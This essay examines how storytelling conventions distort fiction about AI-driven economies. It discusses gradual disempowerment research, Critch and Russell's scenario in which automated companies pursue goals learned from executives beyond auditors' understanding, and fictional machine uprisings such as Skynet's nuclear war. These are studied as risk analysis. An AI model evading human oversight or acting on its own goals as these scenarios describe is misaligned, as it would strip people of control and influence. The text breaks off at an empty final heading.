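# How narrative conventions distort fictional pictures of machine-driven economies

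## Gradual exclusion from an automated economy, and the three conventions at issue

Fiction about intelligent machines usually follows one person, sets that person against an enemy and builds to a moment that changes everything. Audiences expect these narrative conventions. Some critics think the conventions do harm when the subject is a machine-driven economy, one in which machines do most of the producing and, increasingly, the buying and deciding. The critics point out that people could lose their place in such an economy slowly, through many separate decisions that nobody coordinated.

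Suppose an automated economy gradually excluded people over twenty years. Output grows every year, while the share paid as wages shrinks slightly. Few companies announce mass layoffs, but most stop replacing people who retire. Elections go on as before. By the end, most households live on transfers or savings, and employers, sellers and ministers need little from them. Would the stories those people grew up with have helped them notice the change in year five or year ten?

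People are excluded from an economy when they lose income, bargaining power and influence while it keeps growing without them. The hypothesis that this could happen step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, in culture and in the state, is called gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published it under that title in January 2025, and the conference version is Kulveit and colleagues (2025), *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the hypothesis to a general audience in October 2026, and most of its readers had probably not heard of it before.

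### How exclusion could happen without a culprit

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people now keep large institutions working for them. Some are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy, while others arose without anyone designing them. Companies need staff and states need taxpayers, so both have to keep many people reasonably content, whatever their leaders would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over the labour and the thinking, this second kind of influence gradually disappears and the first weakens too. None of this requires a sudden jump in what AI can do.

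People's gradual exclusion from an automated economy begins with ordinary cost-cutting. A firm that can get a task done more cheaply by software will usually do so, and a firm that refuses on principle will lose business to its competitors. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) describes a further incentive in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. An employee trained by a firm can use the new skill to ask for higher pay, whereas spending the same money on an AI system leads to no such demand. The firm therefore has some reason to favour the AI system even where the two would otherwise cost the same.

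Myerson thinks the workers most exposed to displacement by AI are those he calls networkers, who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic because their jobs consisted of taking in texts and data and sending out more. Caretakers, who had to be physically present, are less exposed. Many networkers guide decisions in large organisations, so displacing them would reduce people's influence as well as their income. Myerson also doubts that earlier technology is much of a guide to AI's effects. Motors replaced muscles, and electric communication made human information-processing more useful, which helped a literate middle class grow, whereas AI substitutes for human information-processing. He expects organisations to grow larger while fewer people direct them.

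How quickly people lose their jobs may depend on how firms are organised. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the economics of firms made up of people, AI copies or both, and in its model displacement can be gradual or sudden. It is gradual when people keep a role in mixed firms while their share of the workforce falls. It can be sudden when people work in human-only firms, which survive against AI competitors for a time and can then be displaced together. In the same model, people who are worse than a machine at a job need not lose it straight away. A person can remain worth hiring if the wage is low enough relative to the machine's productivity and the price of computing, and still better than the person's alternatives.

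The next step is a fall in wages as a share of income. Economists usually reply to fears about automation that displaced workers find other jobs as pay adjusts. Myerson accepts this but notes that pay can settle at a lower level if owners of firms and capital receive more of the national income. Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share as having been remarkably stable, at around 60%. Recent American figures look less stable. Ma (2026), in *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay*, reports a calculation by Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, that corporate profits have reached 15.85% of US output, up from 8% in 1982. In June, S&P Global (2026) described a falling labour share and quoted a forecast of new all-time lows as companies adopt more AI. An economist at the bank ING told it that productivity gains were letting many firms delay or reduce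 hiring. Most of the years since 1982 came before AI could do office work, so the long rise in profits must have other causes too. But the rise shows that a shift of this size can continue for decades while a country keeps holding elections.

People who earn less buy less, but firms that have cut their wage bills can still sell to other firms. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, show how this could happen in a short piece of scenario fiction, an invented account of the future written to inform decisions. Their story begins with "management assistant" software that recommends profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff for them, and a later version does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Fully automated companies close deals faster, so they prefer to deal with each other. Companies that insist on keeping people can't match the automated companies'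 prices and go out of business. In time, a group of automated businesses in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing supplies nearly everything its own members need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a production web.

For much of the story, goods become cheaper, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance. The companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors struggle to follow the companies' activities because the paper trails no longer make sense to humans. The story then reaches an inflection point that, Critch and Russell write, the characters can hardly perceive. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web of companies for basic needs and can't switch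 it off without enormous loss.

This partly answers the objection. It describes how demand could survive without human customers, and the competitive pressure behind each step is familiar. But no such loop exists, and the story works only if robots can fill every gap in it. If some essential input still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

The last step concerns the state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, compares the future with today's rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. By the same reasoning, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI capital would have less incentive to look after people. The paper wrongly adds that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though neither is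 a poor country. The comparison may work better without that claim, because a government with oil money can treat its citizens generously and still give them little say, and losing one's say is a large part of exclusion.

The steps can reinforce one another. A government that needs its citizens less has less reason to stop the next round of replacement, and citizens with less income have fewer means to pressure it.

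Writers differ about where this ends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the path down to people who have no viable jobs and cannot afford what they need to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a much more comfortable outcome, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. On this definition, permanent disempowerment requires that people have no realistic way to regain control. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people often do so while keeping ways to take those decisions back. Voters might still hold formal authority after permanent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both outcomes by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment.

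This whole argument is based on incentives, and nobody has observed the full sequence. Businesses routinely cut costs, so that step is better supported than the closed loop of production, which is conjecture.

### Structural, decisive and accumulative risk

This kind of danger fits badly into the two categories that AI policy used for years, misuse (someone deliberately uses the technology to do harm) and accident (the technology behaves in ways nobody intended). *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers danger that arises from incentives and the interaction of many actors, without an accident or anyone's ill intent. Its historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions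 about mobilisation, which on one prominent reading helped to bring on a war that few had sought. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

They also give what amounts to a test for structural risk. A risk is structural if changing the behaviour of one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would leave the danger about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is labour displacement, since AI can make it steadily more attractive to replace workers with capital. The twenty-year case is clearly structural by this test, because if one firm had kept its staff, a competitor would have taken its customers.

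The categories overlap in practice. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because the project's future was in doubt and they feared the brake would make the car look bad beside its rivals. The death was an accident in which identifiable people made a bad choice, but competitive pressure was also a structural cause.

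Critch and Russell reach a similar category by asking who is accountable. Their taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI begins with "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable for the technology. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that a structural harm with no single culprit can still happen very fast.

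*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even when the AI systems involved are far below superintelligence and gain no control themselves.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. People usually picture the decisive type, in which an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on the subject, who takes catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In the accumulative type, smaller harms build up over time and weaken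 a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while manipulation, surveillance and insecurity have been wearing down other parts of society.

People often confuse accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment, a closely related idea. Kasirzadeh's accumulation ends in a collapse that could be dated afterwards, whereas gradual disempowerment can run its whole course without one, since a society may drift past the point of no return while its shops are still full.

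### The human protagonist, the visible villain and the turning point

The human protagonist is a person whom the story follows and whose choices largely decide the outcome. In *The Matrix* (1999), a civilisation of machines farms people for energy, and the film follows one office programmer, Neo, who learns the truth and turns out to be able to fight back. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces this convention to storytelling's general preference for "human actors enacting human dramas". That preference also helps explain why fictional machines so often have human bodies.

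The visible villain is a character, human or machine, whom the audience can see and blame. In *The Terminator* (1984), the threat from a future war with machines takes the form of a single armed killer with a metal skeleton under its skin. The pattern goes back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), however, contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with those of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

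A turning point is a single datable event that changes everything in the story. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the defence network Skynet starts a nuclear war on 29 August 1997.

The three conventions tend to appear together for reasons of craft. In an analysis of *Mission: Impossible III*, the film scholar David Bordwell lists goals first among five principles that he and Kristin Thompson consider crucial to most Hollywood films. The protagonist and antagonist each want something, and their efforts to get it drive the story. If their goals are incompatible, they will eventually confront each other, which gives the film its turning point.

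There are four main views about what these conventions do to fictional pictures of a machine-driven economy:

- Dramatic form misleads, because it gives exclusion a face and a date that the real process might never have; a related worry is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of overrating the probability of scenarios that make good stories.
- Fiction can show slow change, so any distortion comes from what particular writers and studios choose to make.
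- A sudden or violent break is realistic, a view that draws support from the more abrupt of two AI failure stories that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2019, and from the complaint of Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and collective agency.
- Dramatised warnings are worth their cost, because a vivid and partly wrong story may move people to act where an accurate one would go unread.

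## The view that dramatic form misrepresents economic change

On this view, even an honest, well-informed writer would misdescribe people's slow exclusion from an economy by giving it a protagonist, a villain and a turning point. The claim therefore covers good films about automation as well as bad ones, which a critic can always blame on the people who made them. A small numerical example makes the claim easier to judge.

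### Ten thousand clerks, told twice

Imagine an insurer with 20,000 clerks in 200 offices. Every year one clerk in ten leaves, to retire, move away or take another job. The office managers fill 44 of every hundred vacancies and leave the rest empty, since each year the software handles a little more of the paperwork. These invented figures give the following personnel record, rounded to the nearest ten:

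| Year | Clerks at start | Left | Hired | Clerks at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 880 | 18,880 |
| 4 | 16,820 | 1,680 | 740 | 15,880 |
| 8 | 13,360 | 1,340 | 590 | 12,610 |
| 12 | 10,610 | 1,060 | 470 | 10,020 |

After twelve years, the insurer has ten thousand fewer clerks' jobs. It has dismissed nobody and has hired about 7,800 people, so new staff have kept arriving in its offices. A typical office of a hundred clerks loses five or six posts in the first year and about three in the last. Many of the people who lost out never worked there. They would have applied for posts that no manager advertised, and the record doesn't include them.

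A film treatment of the same events might run like this:

> Maureen Pike has settled claims in the same small-town office for twenty-six years, and her daughter has just started at the next desk. That summer a new chief executive, Peter Haddow, buys a system that can do the work of ten thousand clerks. One Friday in October he dismisses all ten thousand by text message. While clearing her desk, Maureen finds a file proving that Haddow knew the system was rejecting valid claims. She drives through the night to the shareholders' meeting and reads it aloud. Haddow resigns. On Monday the office reopens, and Maureen's daughter returns to work.

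The screenwriter had to make a lot of changes to get there:

- Added: the dismissals, Haddow's plan, the incriminating file and a remedy that works.
- Dropped: the 200 managers and their reasons, the 7,800 new recruits, the yearly improvements in the software, any customers whose premiums fell, and everyone who would have applied for a job that no longer existed.
- Moved: twelve years into one Friday, the decision from the branch offices to headquarters, and the loss from people who never got a job to people who had one.

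A better screenwriter would cut the file and the drive through the night, but would find the dismissals much harder to cut, because without them the audience never sees anyone lose anything. That difficulty is the best evidence in this example that dramatic form itself causes some of the distortion.

### The protagonist

Maureen gives the audience a reason to care about a number, but her story misleads them about who bears the loss, since the typical departing clerk in the record retired or found other work. More importantly, the plot depends on her choice, whereas in the record a manager who filled every vacancy for twelve years would have saved about fifty of ten thousand posts.

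The German playwright Bertolt Brecht (1929) claimed in *On form and subject-matter* that petroleum resists the five-act form, the traditional structure of a tragedy. The playwright Heiner Müller later took up the line in Kluge's *The Poet as Metaphor Slingshot*, a filmed conversation that starts from the question of whether the collapse of the Soviet Union is dramatic material. Müller answers that "Oil resists the five acts" and describes how hard it is to dramatise huge processes that don't follow anybody's biography.

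When Brecht wrote this, he had already abandoned *Jae Fleischhacker in Chikago*, a play set around the Chicago wheat exchange that he worked on from 1924 until about 1929. According to *The Temporality of Critique* (2017), the subject was topical because bread prices in Germany were swinging sharply and many people blamed trading in commodity futures. Newspapers reported on the exchanges as though they were boxing matches. Brecht's main source, Frank Norris's novel *The Pit* (1903), had turned the market into one man's story. Its hero, Curtis Jadwin, corners the wheat market, becomes obsessed with speculation, goes bankrupt and nearly destroys his marriage.

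Brecht never gave his material a comparable shape. *In the Stockyards of Finance* (2021) describes the 270 surviving documents, which include unfinished dialogues, newspaper cuttings on finance and plotlines that hardly match the scenes he wrote. In 1935 he called the project an "industrial accident" and recalled that he began reading Marx instead of writing the play.

Defenders of the form argument can easily rely too heavily on Brecht's recollection, which *In the Stockyards of Finance* treats as hyperbole. Scholars also disagree about a poem he wrote in 1926, in which a speaker tries to tell people not yet born about a Chicago wheat trader and gives up because they can't understand him. Patrick Primavesi read the poem as an announcement that the play had failed. *The Temporality of Critique* replies that Brecht was hard at work on the project that year, and takes the poem to be about the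 failure of one particular way of telling stories. In the poem itself, the listeners are confused because they live in a time without wheat traders. Brecht did later finish a play about the Chicago meat market, *Saint Joan of the Stockyards*.

Ella Hickson's *Oil* (2016), a more recent play, comes close to a direct test of his claim about petroleum. It covers the age of oil from 1889 to 2051 in five parts. In *Ecology in a Loop*, Riedelsheimer and Vaziri (2023) argue that theatre copes badly with such subjects because it stages dealings between human beings and because a performance has little time and space. They then show how Hickson gets around these limits. She follows the same mother and daughter, May and Amy, through the whole period, from a freezing Cornish farm to Tehran, Hampstead, Baghdad and back to the farm. In each part the characters repeat much the same conflict over energy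 and who pays for it.

So a playwright can fit petroleum into five acts if she gives up a realistic human lifespan. Hickson gave that up but still needed a protagonist, May.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci puts more of the blame on habit. In her 2019 *Scientific American* essay, "The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones", she distinguishes psychological from sociological storytelling. In psychological stories, events follow from the characters' inner lives. In sociological ones, the characters still have personalities and make choices, but institutions and incentives strongly shape what they do, and they then find reasons to justify it. Her rough test for a sociological story is whether a viewer can imagine making the same choices as any of the characters, including the bad ones.

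Tufekci's main example is *Game of Thrones*, a television series about noble families fighting over a throne. Near the end of the first season, the writers killed Ned Stark, the character they had built the show around, and the story continued without him. She thinks this was possible because the show didn't explain events through any one person. She sees the same quality in *The Wire*, a drama about Baltimore in which each season centered on an institution more than a person.

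She connects this to her own work on digital technology and machine intelligence, fields in which journalists write a great deal about the personalities of company founders. She argues that replacing the person in charge without changing the incentives wouldn't produce dramatically different results. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a similar test for structural risk, which is whether changing one person's behaviour would remove the danger. Likewise, Haddow doesn't explain the clerks' losses, because the managers would still have had the software and the budgets under a kinder chief executive.

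Tufekci's essay supports the argument about form less than it first appears to. If two popular series could tell sociological stories for years, television drama allows them. She thinks Hollywood writers mostly lack the tools to write them. She also suggests that the dominance of hero stories is arguably why societies are struggling with the current technological transition, but the essay offers no evidence about audiences to support so large a claim. Part of the habit she describes is what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and one's own by circumstances. Viewers may therefore already prefer personal explanations when they arrive at the cinema.

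### The villain

The job losses in the personnel record resulted from thousands of decisions by managers who each had a vacancy, a budget and slightly better software. None of them needed to want ten thousand clerks gone. The screenwriter invents Haddow, who does want that, and so turns the combined result into one person's intention, which the audience can hate and the heroine can expose.

The American critic Fredric Jameson offered an explanation for why storytellers do this. He borrowed the term "cognitive mapping" from the urban planner Kevin Lynch, who had studied how people picture the cities they live in. Jameson applied it to the gap between a person's own position and the whole class structure around them (Chatterjee, 2025, *Negative Totalization*). His example is London under the British Empire, where daily life depended on what happened in India, Jamaica and Hong Kong, but Londoners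 could not have learned this by looking around the city.

People who can't picture such a system may imagine a conspiracy instead. Chatterjee quotes Jameson's description of conspiracy as "the poor person's cognitive mapping in the postmodern age". In *Postmodernism, or the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism*, Jameson discusses popular thrillers he calls "high tech paranoia", in which rival secret agencies conspire through a worldwide computer network. He thinks their computers and conspiracies stand in for the global economic system, which is even harder to grasp. He considers these stories a real, though "degraded", attempt to think about that system.

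Jameson also linked changes in film plots to changes in business. Literariness' *Fredric Jameson and Film Theory* (2018) reports his argument that in the age of the multinational corporation, one individual's story could no longer credibly have the significance it once had. Westerns and heist films of the 1960s moved towards teams and organisations. Francis Ford Coppola then remade the myth of the Mafia around an organised conspiracy.

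*Orienting towards the social totality* (Toscano, 2024) describes the method Jameson found in such films as "using a nightmare we understand to conjure up a nightmare we can't even imagine". On this reading, a film about a hostile machine network might already be about the economy. Its makers would be right that distant events are connected but wrong to suppose that somebody arranged them. A viewer who took the hostile network literally would look for a plotter or an off switch, and Critch and Russell's production web has neither.

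Jameson's claim is hard to test because it is an interpretation of films, and someone who thinks a spy thriller is just about spies can't easily be proved wrong. His own vocabulary also carries a risk, since a critic who explains everything by the logic of "the system" may have found another hidden mover that only sounds more respectable.

Leaving out the villain can also make a story inaccurate if nobody has checked whether there was one. Schwarz's *Brecht's Relevance* opens with satirical lines from *Saint Joan of the Stockyards* that begin "No one's to blame for crises!" and describe the laws of economics as changeless and inscrutable. People who profit from a crisis have good reason to talk like that. Suppose the insurer's headquarters had quietly told managers to fill only 44 vacancies in every hundred. The personnel record would look the same, but someone would have signed a policy,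 and the screenwriter's guess about Haddow would be partly right.

### The turning point

In the film, all the dismissals happen on one Friday, whereas in the record the insurer loses an average of about three posts per working day across 200 offices. Any date a writer chose as the turning point would be arbitrary, and it would teach the audience that such changes happen on a particular day.

The literary scholar Rob Nixon examines this problem in relation to pollution, deforestation and the after-effects of war in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He defines slow violence as violence that "occurs gradually and out of sight", with delayed and scattered destruction that people typically don't regard as violence at all. Burning towers and tsunamis hold people's attention better than a slow build-up of toxins does. Nixon asks how writers can make stories out of disasters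 that are anonymous and "star nobody".

Nixon distinguishes his idea from "structural violence", a term the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969. Galtung meant harm that social arrangements cause without any individual attacker, such as unequal rates of illness under a commercial health system. Nixon finds this concept too static and wants to emphasise time. By the time harm from a slow process appears, its original cause may be years in the past and easy to forget. Politicians have little reason to act, because any benefit would come during somebody else's term.

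Nixon's point about timing applies well to the clerks. A manager who leaves a post empty in year three contributes to a shortage of jobs that a school-leaver meets in year ten, and neither is likely to connect the two. But "violence" is a poor word for what happens to the clerks. Nixon's victims have poison in their bodies, whereas some of the insurer's clerks were delighted to retire, and a person who never saw an advertisement may have found something better. Slow poisoning is also easier to prove than slow exclusion, because toxins leave physical traces that a scientist can measure decades later.

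Nixon still sees a role for drama. He wants writers to find stories and symbols urgent enough to move the public, and he credits Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) with doing this for the pesticide DDT. His own book opens with a confidential 1991 memo in which Lawrence Summers, then at the World Bank, defended the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country. The opening is effective because it connects a dispersed process to a named official and a date.

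The last season of *Game of Thrones* contains a clear case of compression. Daenerys Targaryen begins the series by freeing slaves, and over the years the weapons she relies on gradually change her. Then, as the bells of a defeated city ring in surrender, she suddenly begins to massacre its people. Tufekci quotes D. B. Weiss, one of the two showrunners, as saying he doesn't think she had decided on it beforehand. Tufekci thinks the show could have kept the same outcome and told it as the story of a ruler corrupted by power. The writers had several seasons of material for a gradual change, but they attributed the massacre to a single moment on a wall.

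### What endings do

The insurance film ends on Monday morning with the office open again. According to the personnel record, the company has about 10,000 clerks at the start of year thirteen, and one in ten leaves during the year.

Victory, revolt and collapse all end a story by stopping the process that drove it. *Catastrophe of the Catastrophe* (2023) quotes Aristotle's definition of an ending as something that follows from earlier events but "need not be followed by anything else". Few economic events are endings in this sense. A bankrupt company leaves behind creditors and former staff, and its competitors take over its customers.

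*Catastrophe of the Catastrophe* traces the modern form of the rule to the German novelist and playwright Gustav Freytag. In 1863 he drew dramatic action as a pyramid with five parts: introduction, rise, climax, fall and catastrophe. The hero's fortunes decline after the climax, but the playwright must keep heightening the effects until the end of the play, and the catastrophe must end the action completely. Freytag warned playwrights against sparing the hero's life out of tender-heartedness. The essay argues that this shape suits isolated booms and busts but fits the longer history of capitalism badly, because capitalism has survived one disaster after another and kept expanding.

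Even a bleak ending offers an audience some reassurance about a machine-driven economy, because it implies that an intolerable arrangement will break down. People who expect a breakdown may wait for it, but the gradual exclusion described earlier could continue beyond its twentieth year without one.

Historians and journalists can make the same mistake as playwrights. Nixon cites a 2003 *New York Times* editorial that counted the Vietnamese whom the United States had killed or helped kill "during our dozen years there". Because the count ended with the war, it left out hundreds of thousands of others who died later from the effects of Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed.

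In 1923 the Soviet theatre scholar Vladimir Volkenstein replaced Freytag's pyramid with a rising flight of steps. He argued that a play can contain several catastrophes, each pushing the action forward. He also distinguished the hero's catastrophe from the community's, which may come when the hero first disrupts the community, long before the final scene. The steps describe an economy that survives its crises better than the pyramid does, but each step is still a dramatic event, and the insurer's twelve years contain no such events.

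The history of playwriting manuals also casts some doubt on the idea that stories must have this shape. Freytag's book went through six German editions and reached the United States in translation in 1894. American manuals had started to appear in 1890, and universities began to teach playwriting as a technique. If teachers and commercial theatre helped to spread the pyramid, part of what critics call dramatic form is a professional habit about 150 years old. The wish for some kind of ending may be more basic. In 1967 the critic Frank Kermode argued that people use stories to make sense of their lives and of history, and Macmillan Learning's *The Sense of an Ending* applies his argument to popular television.

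### Ghosh's argument and the objection from genre fiction

The Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh made the best-known version of the argument about form in *The Great Derangement* (2016), which discusses the novel and climate change. He argues that hundred-year storms and freak tornadoes feel too improbable for serious literary fiction, so they end up in other genres. The Rumpus' *The Great Derangement by Amitav Ghosh* (2017) connects this to the "calculus of probability" that social realism favours. Dialogue Earth's *Why we do not hear the waters* summarises a second part of his argument, that the Western novel's long middle-class development left it fixated on individuals, their close surroundings and their inner lives.

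Only the second part of Ghosh's argument, about the fixation on individuals, helps to explain fiction about economic exclusion. A novelist who keeps to one clerk's point of view can report that the next desk is empty but has no easy way to show ten thousand empty desks. The first part does not apply, because it concerns storms that are too unlikely for a realist novel, while an unfilled vacancy is so ordinary that a novelist could mention it on any page without readers noticing.

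The main objection to Ghosh is that he defines serious fiction too narrowly and overlooks genre writing. Ursula Heise, the chief scholarly critic on this point, makes the case in *Climate Stories*. Ghosh does know the genre. A science-fiction writer and physicist, commenting on his book in *Strange Horizons*, points out that Ghosh's novel *The Calcutta Chromosome* won the Arthur C. Clarke Award for science fiction, although Ghosh doesn't regard it as science fiction. Ghosh also complains that the literary world has banished the genre to its outhouses, so his defenders can say that he is reporting a prejudice rather than sharing it.

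That defence only partly works. If novelists outside the literary mainstream have been writing about the climate for decades, the failure belongs to reviewers, prize juries and others who decide what counts as serious, rather than to the novel as a form. Ghosh does allow some exceptions, including Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behaviour* and Ian McEwan's *Solar*.

His better reply, reported in Kenyon Review's *The Great Derangement by Amitav Ghosh*, is that climate fiction persistently takes place in a disastrous future, whereas the age of human influence on the planet also includes the recent past and the present. The same complaint would apply to any story that opens after the machines have taken over. Its writer can cover the twelve years of unfilled vacancies in a line of backstory, so the reader doesn't see how the change happened. But this is a criticism of where many writers choose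 to begin, and they could begin earlier.

The objection from genre is even stronger for machine-driven economies than for climate, because most fiction about them is science fiction, and a critic who excluded it would have little left to judge. The conventions could still be at fault once science fiction is included, since it also has plenty of heroes, villains and last battles. But the claim about form then has to hold for a much larger and stranger collection of books, including some whose authors avoid the conventions.

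Ghosh had earlier argued that the novel is poorly suited to telling stories about oil and that nobody had yet developed a form that works. Nearly every contributor to *Oil Fictions*, a collection that Stacey Balkan and Swaralipi Nandi edited in 2021, refers to that argument, and most of them defend the novel as an effective way to convey what it's like to live with oil. Scholars who study oil novels may be inclined to defend them, but their work and Hickson's play together still give reason to prefer a weaker claim, that the conventions make slow economic change hard to dramatise and that writers usually do what is easier.

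## The view that familiar stories bias judgements of probability

If writers usually write what is easier, audiences see many stories about machine uprisings and very few about unfilled vacancies. If they later have to judge which is more likely, they can easily mistake familiarity for probability, even when they know the stories are fiction.

### Bostrom's good-story bias

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom also asks whether psychology gives any reason to adjust estimates of these risks. He argues that if films, television and novels shape people's intuitions about which futures are realistic, audiences will tend to overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story, because storytellers choose futures that are entertaining. He calls this good-story bias. The assumption about people's intuitions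 seems fair, since much of what people hear about the future comes from entertainment.

His example is a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than a future in which human heroes fight off robot warriors, but few people make such films because they wouldn't be fun to watch. He suggests that anyone who suspects this bias may want to treat exciting hypotheses as somewhat less likely and boring ones as somewhat more likely.

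Bostrom doesn't measure the bias. He calls research on risk perception messy and its findings ambiguous, and he warns against applying even firm results about personal risks directly to the risk of extinction. His argument also depends on how much of a person's picture of the future comes from fiction, and an economist who has spent ten years on labour statistics presumably has other material to draw on.

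steven0461, Crowley and colleagues, in *Good-Story Bias*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, credit Bostrom with the term but place the fault with forecasters, who polish their predictions until they sound good as stories. The two versions can compound each other. A forecaster picks the gripping scenario, and an audience raised on films finds it plausible.

### What selection does to the odds

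A simple formula shows how strong the effect could be. Odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, so a 60% chance against a 40% chance gives odds of 60 to 40. For somebody who judges only by the stories they have heard:

**felt odds = true odds × (rate of telling gradual stories ÷ rate of telling sudden stories)**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 possible futures in which people lose their place in a machine-driven economy, gradually in 60 of them and suddenly in 40. Writers turn nine in ten of the sudden futures into stories but only one in ten of the gradual ones, so the audience hears 36 sudden stories and 6 gradual ones. Someone who judges by these stories will put the probability of gradual exclusion at 6 in 42, or about 14%, when the true figure is 60%. In the formula, the true odds of 60/40 are multiplied by 1/9, because gradual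 futures are one-ninth as likely to become stories, which gives felt odds of 1 to 6.

The example assumes that the audience makes no allowance for how writers choose their cases. Economists call this mistake selection neglect. Many people make it in laboratory experiments. They can do much better when they know the exact rule used to pick the cases, but filmgoers don't know it.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a 1978 experiment in which people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, when disease killed about 16 times as many. If those people had judged only by the deaths they heard about, each accidental death would have had to reach them about 16 times as readily as each death from disease. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that selective reporting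 correlated very strongly with people's errors, at 0.85 and 0.89. The correlation doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, because editors and readers may share a taste for the dramatic.

### Invented cases are not a sample

Still, those newspaper reports described real deaths, so a reader who knew how editors chose which deaths to report could in principle estimate the true death rates. A filmgoer can't do this because the events in a film are invented.

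Yudkowsky (2007) makes roughly this objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complains that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He quotes Bostrom's point with approval but argues that correcting for particular distortions isn't enough. Some people defend *The Matrix* as an example of what could happen, and he replies that it isn't an example of anything because it never happened.

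The formula shows the difference between the two arguments. It starts with the true odds and then filters them, as though writers had looked at the hundred futures and picked their favourites. No writer has seen those futures, so if the true odds shifted tomorrow from 60:40 to 90:10, the studios would go on making the same films. If stories carry no information about the future, and writers prefer sudden ones by nine to one, the audience's felt odds will be 1:9 whatever the true odds are. A careful viewer who multiplies by nine then arrives at even odds, which is about where somebody who knew nothing might have started.

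That is probably too harsh on writers who do research, and Yudkowsky leaves some room for them. He recalls someone citing a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person. He decided that he could cite Vinge's choice to write the character that way, and give that choice whatever weight a novelist's opinion deserves. A well-informed novelist's guess is a kind of expert opinion, though readers can rarely tell from a story which parts the novelist believes.

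Even a well-informed novelist can't put uncertainty into the plot. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A forecaster can divide belief among several futures and admit to not knowing, but a storyteller has to pick one and add details as small as the colour of somebody's earrings.

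He also objects to where discussions start. He measures how specific a claim is in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities still open. A claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to establish. The first 98 would leave only about four possibilities, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find those few candidates. Someone who opens by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that work. The discussion then turns to who would win a war between people and machines, and nobody asks whether there would be a war. People discussing the economy could likewise argue about which company will seize control without asking whether any company needs to.

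Yudkowsky thinks people treat *Terminator* as a historical precedent, as if its war had happened on another planet much like Earth. He doesn't claim that viewers believe the film, and he points out that fans did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. His evidence is his own experience of conversations. The essay doesn't estimate how often people commit this fallacy or how much harm it does them, and its only probabilities are in the joke about the sword. A commenter on the essay criticised him by his own standard, and the complaint is reasonable, because experiments are needed to find out how far films change beliefs.

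### Why added detail convinces

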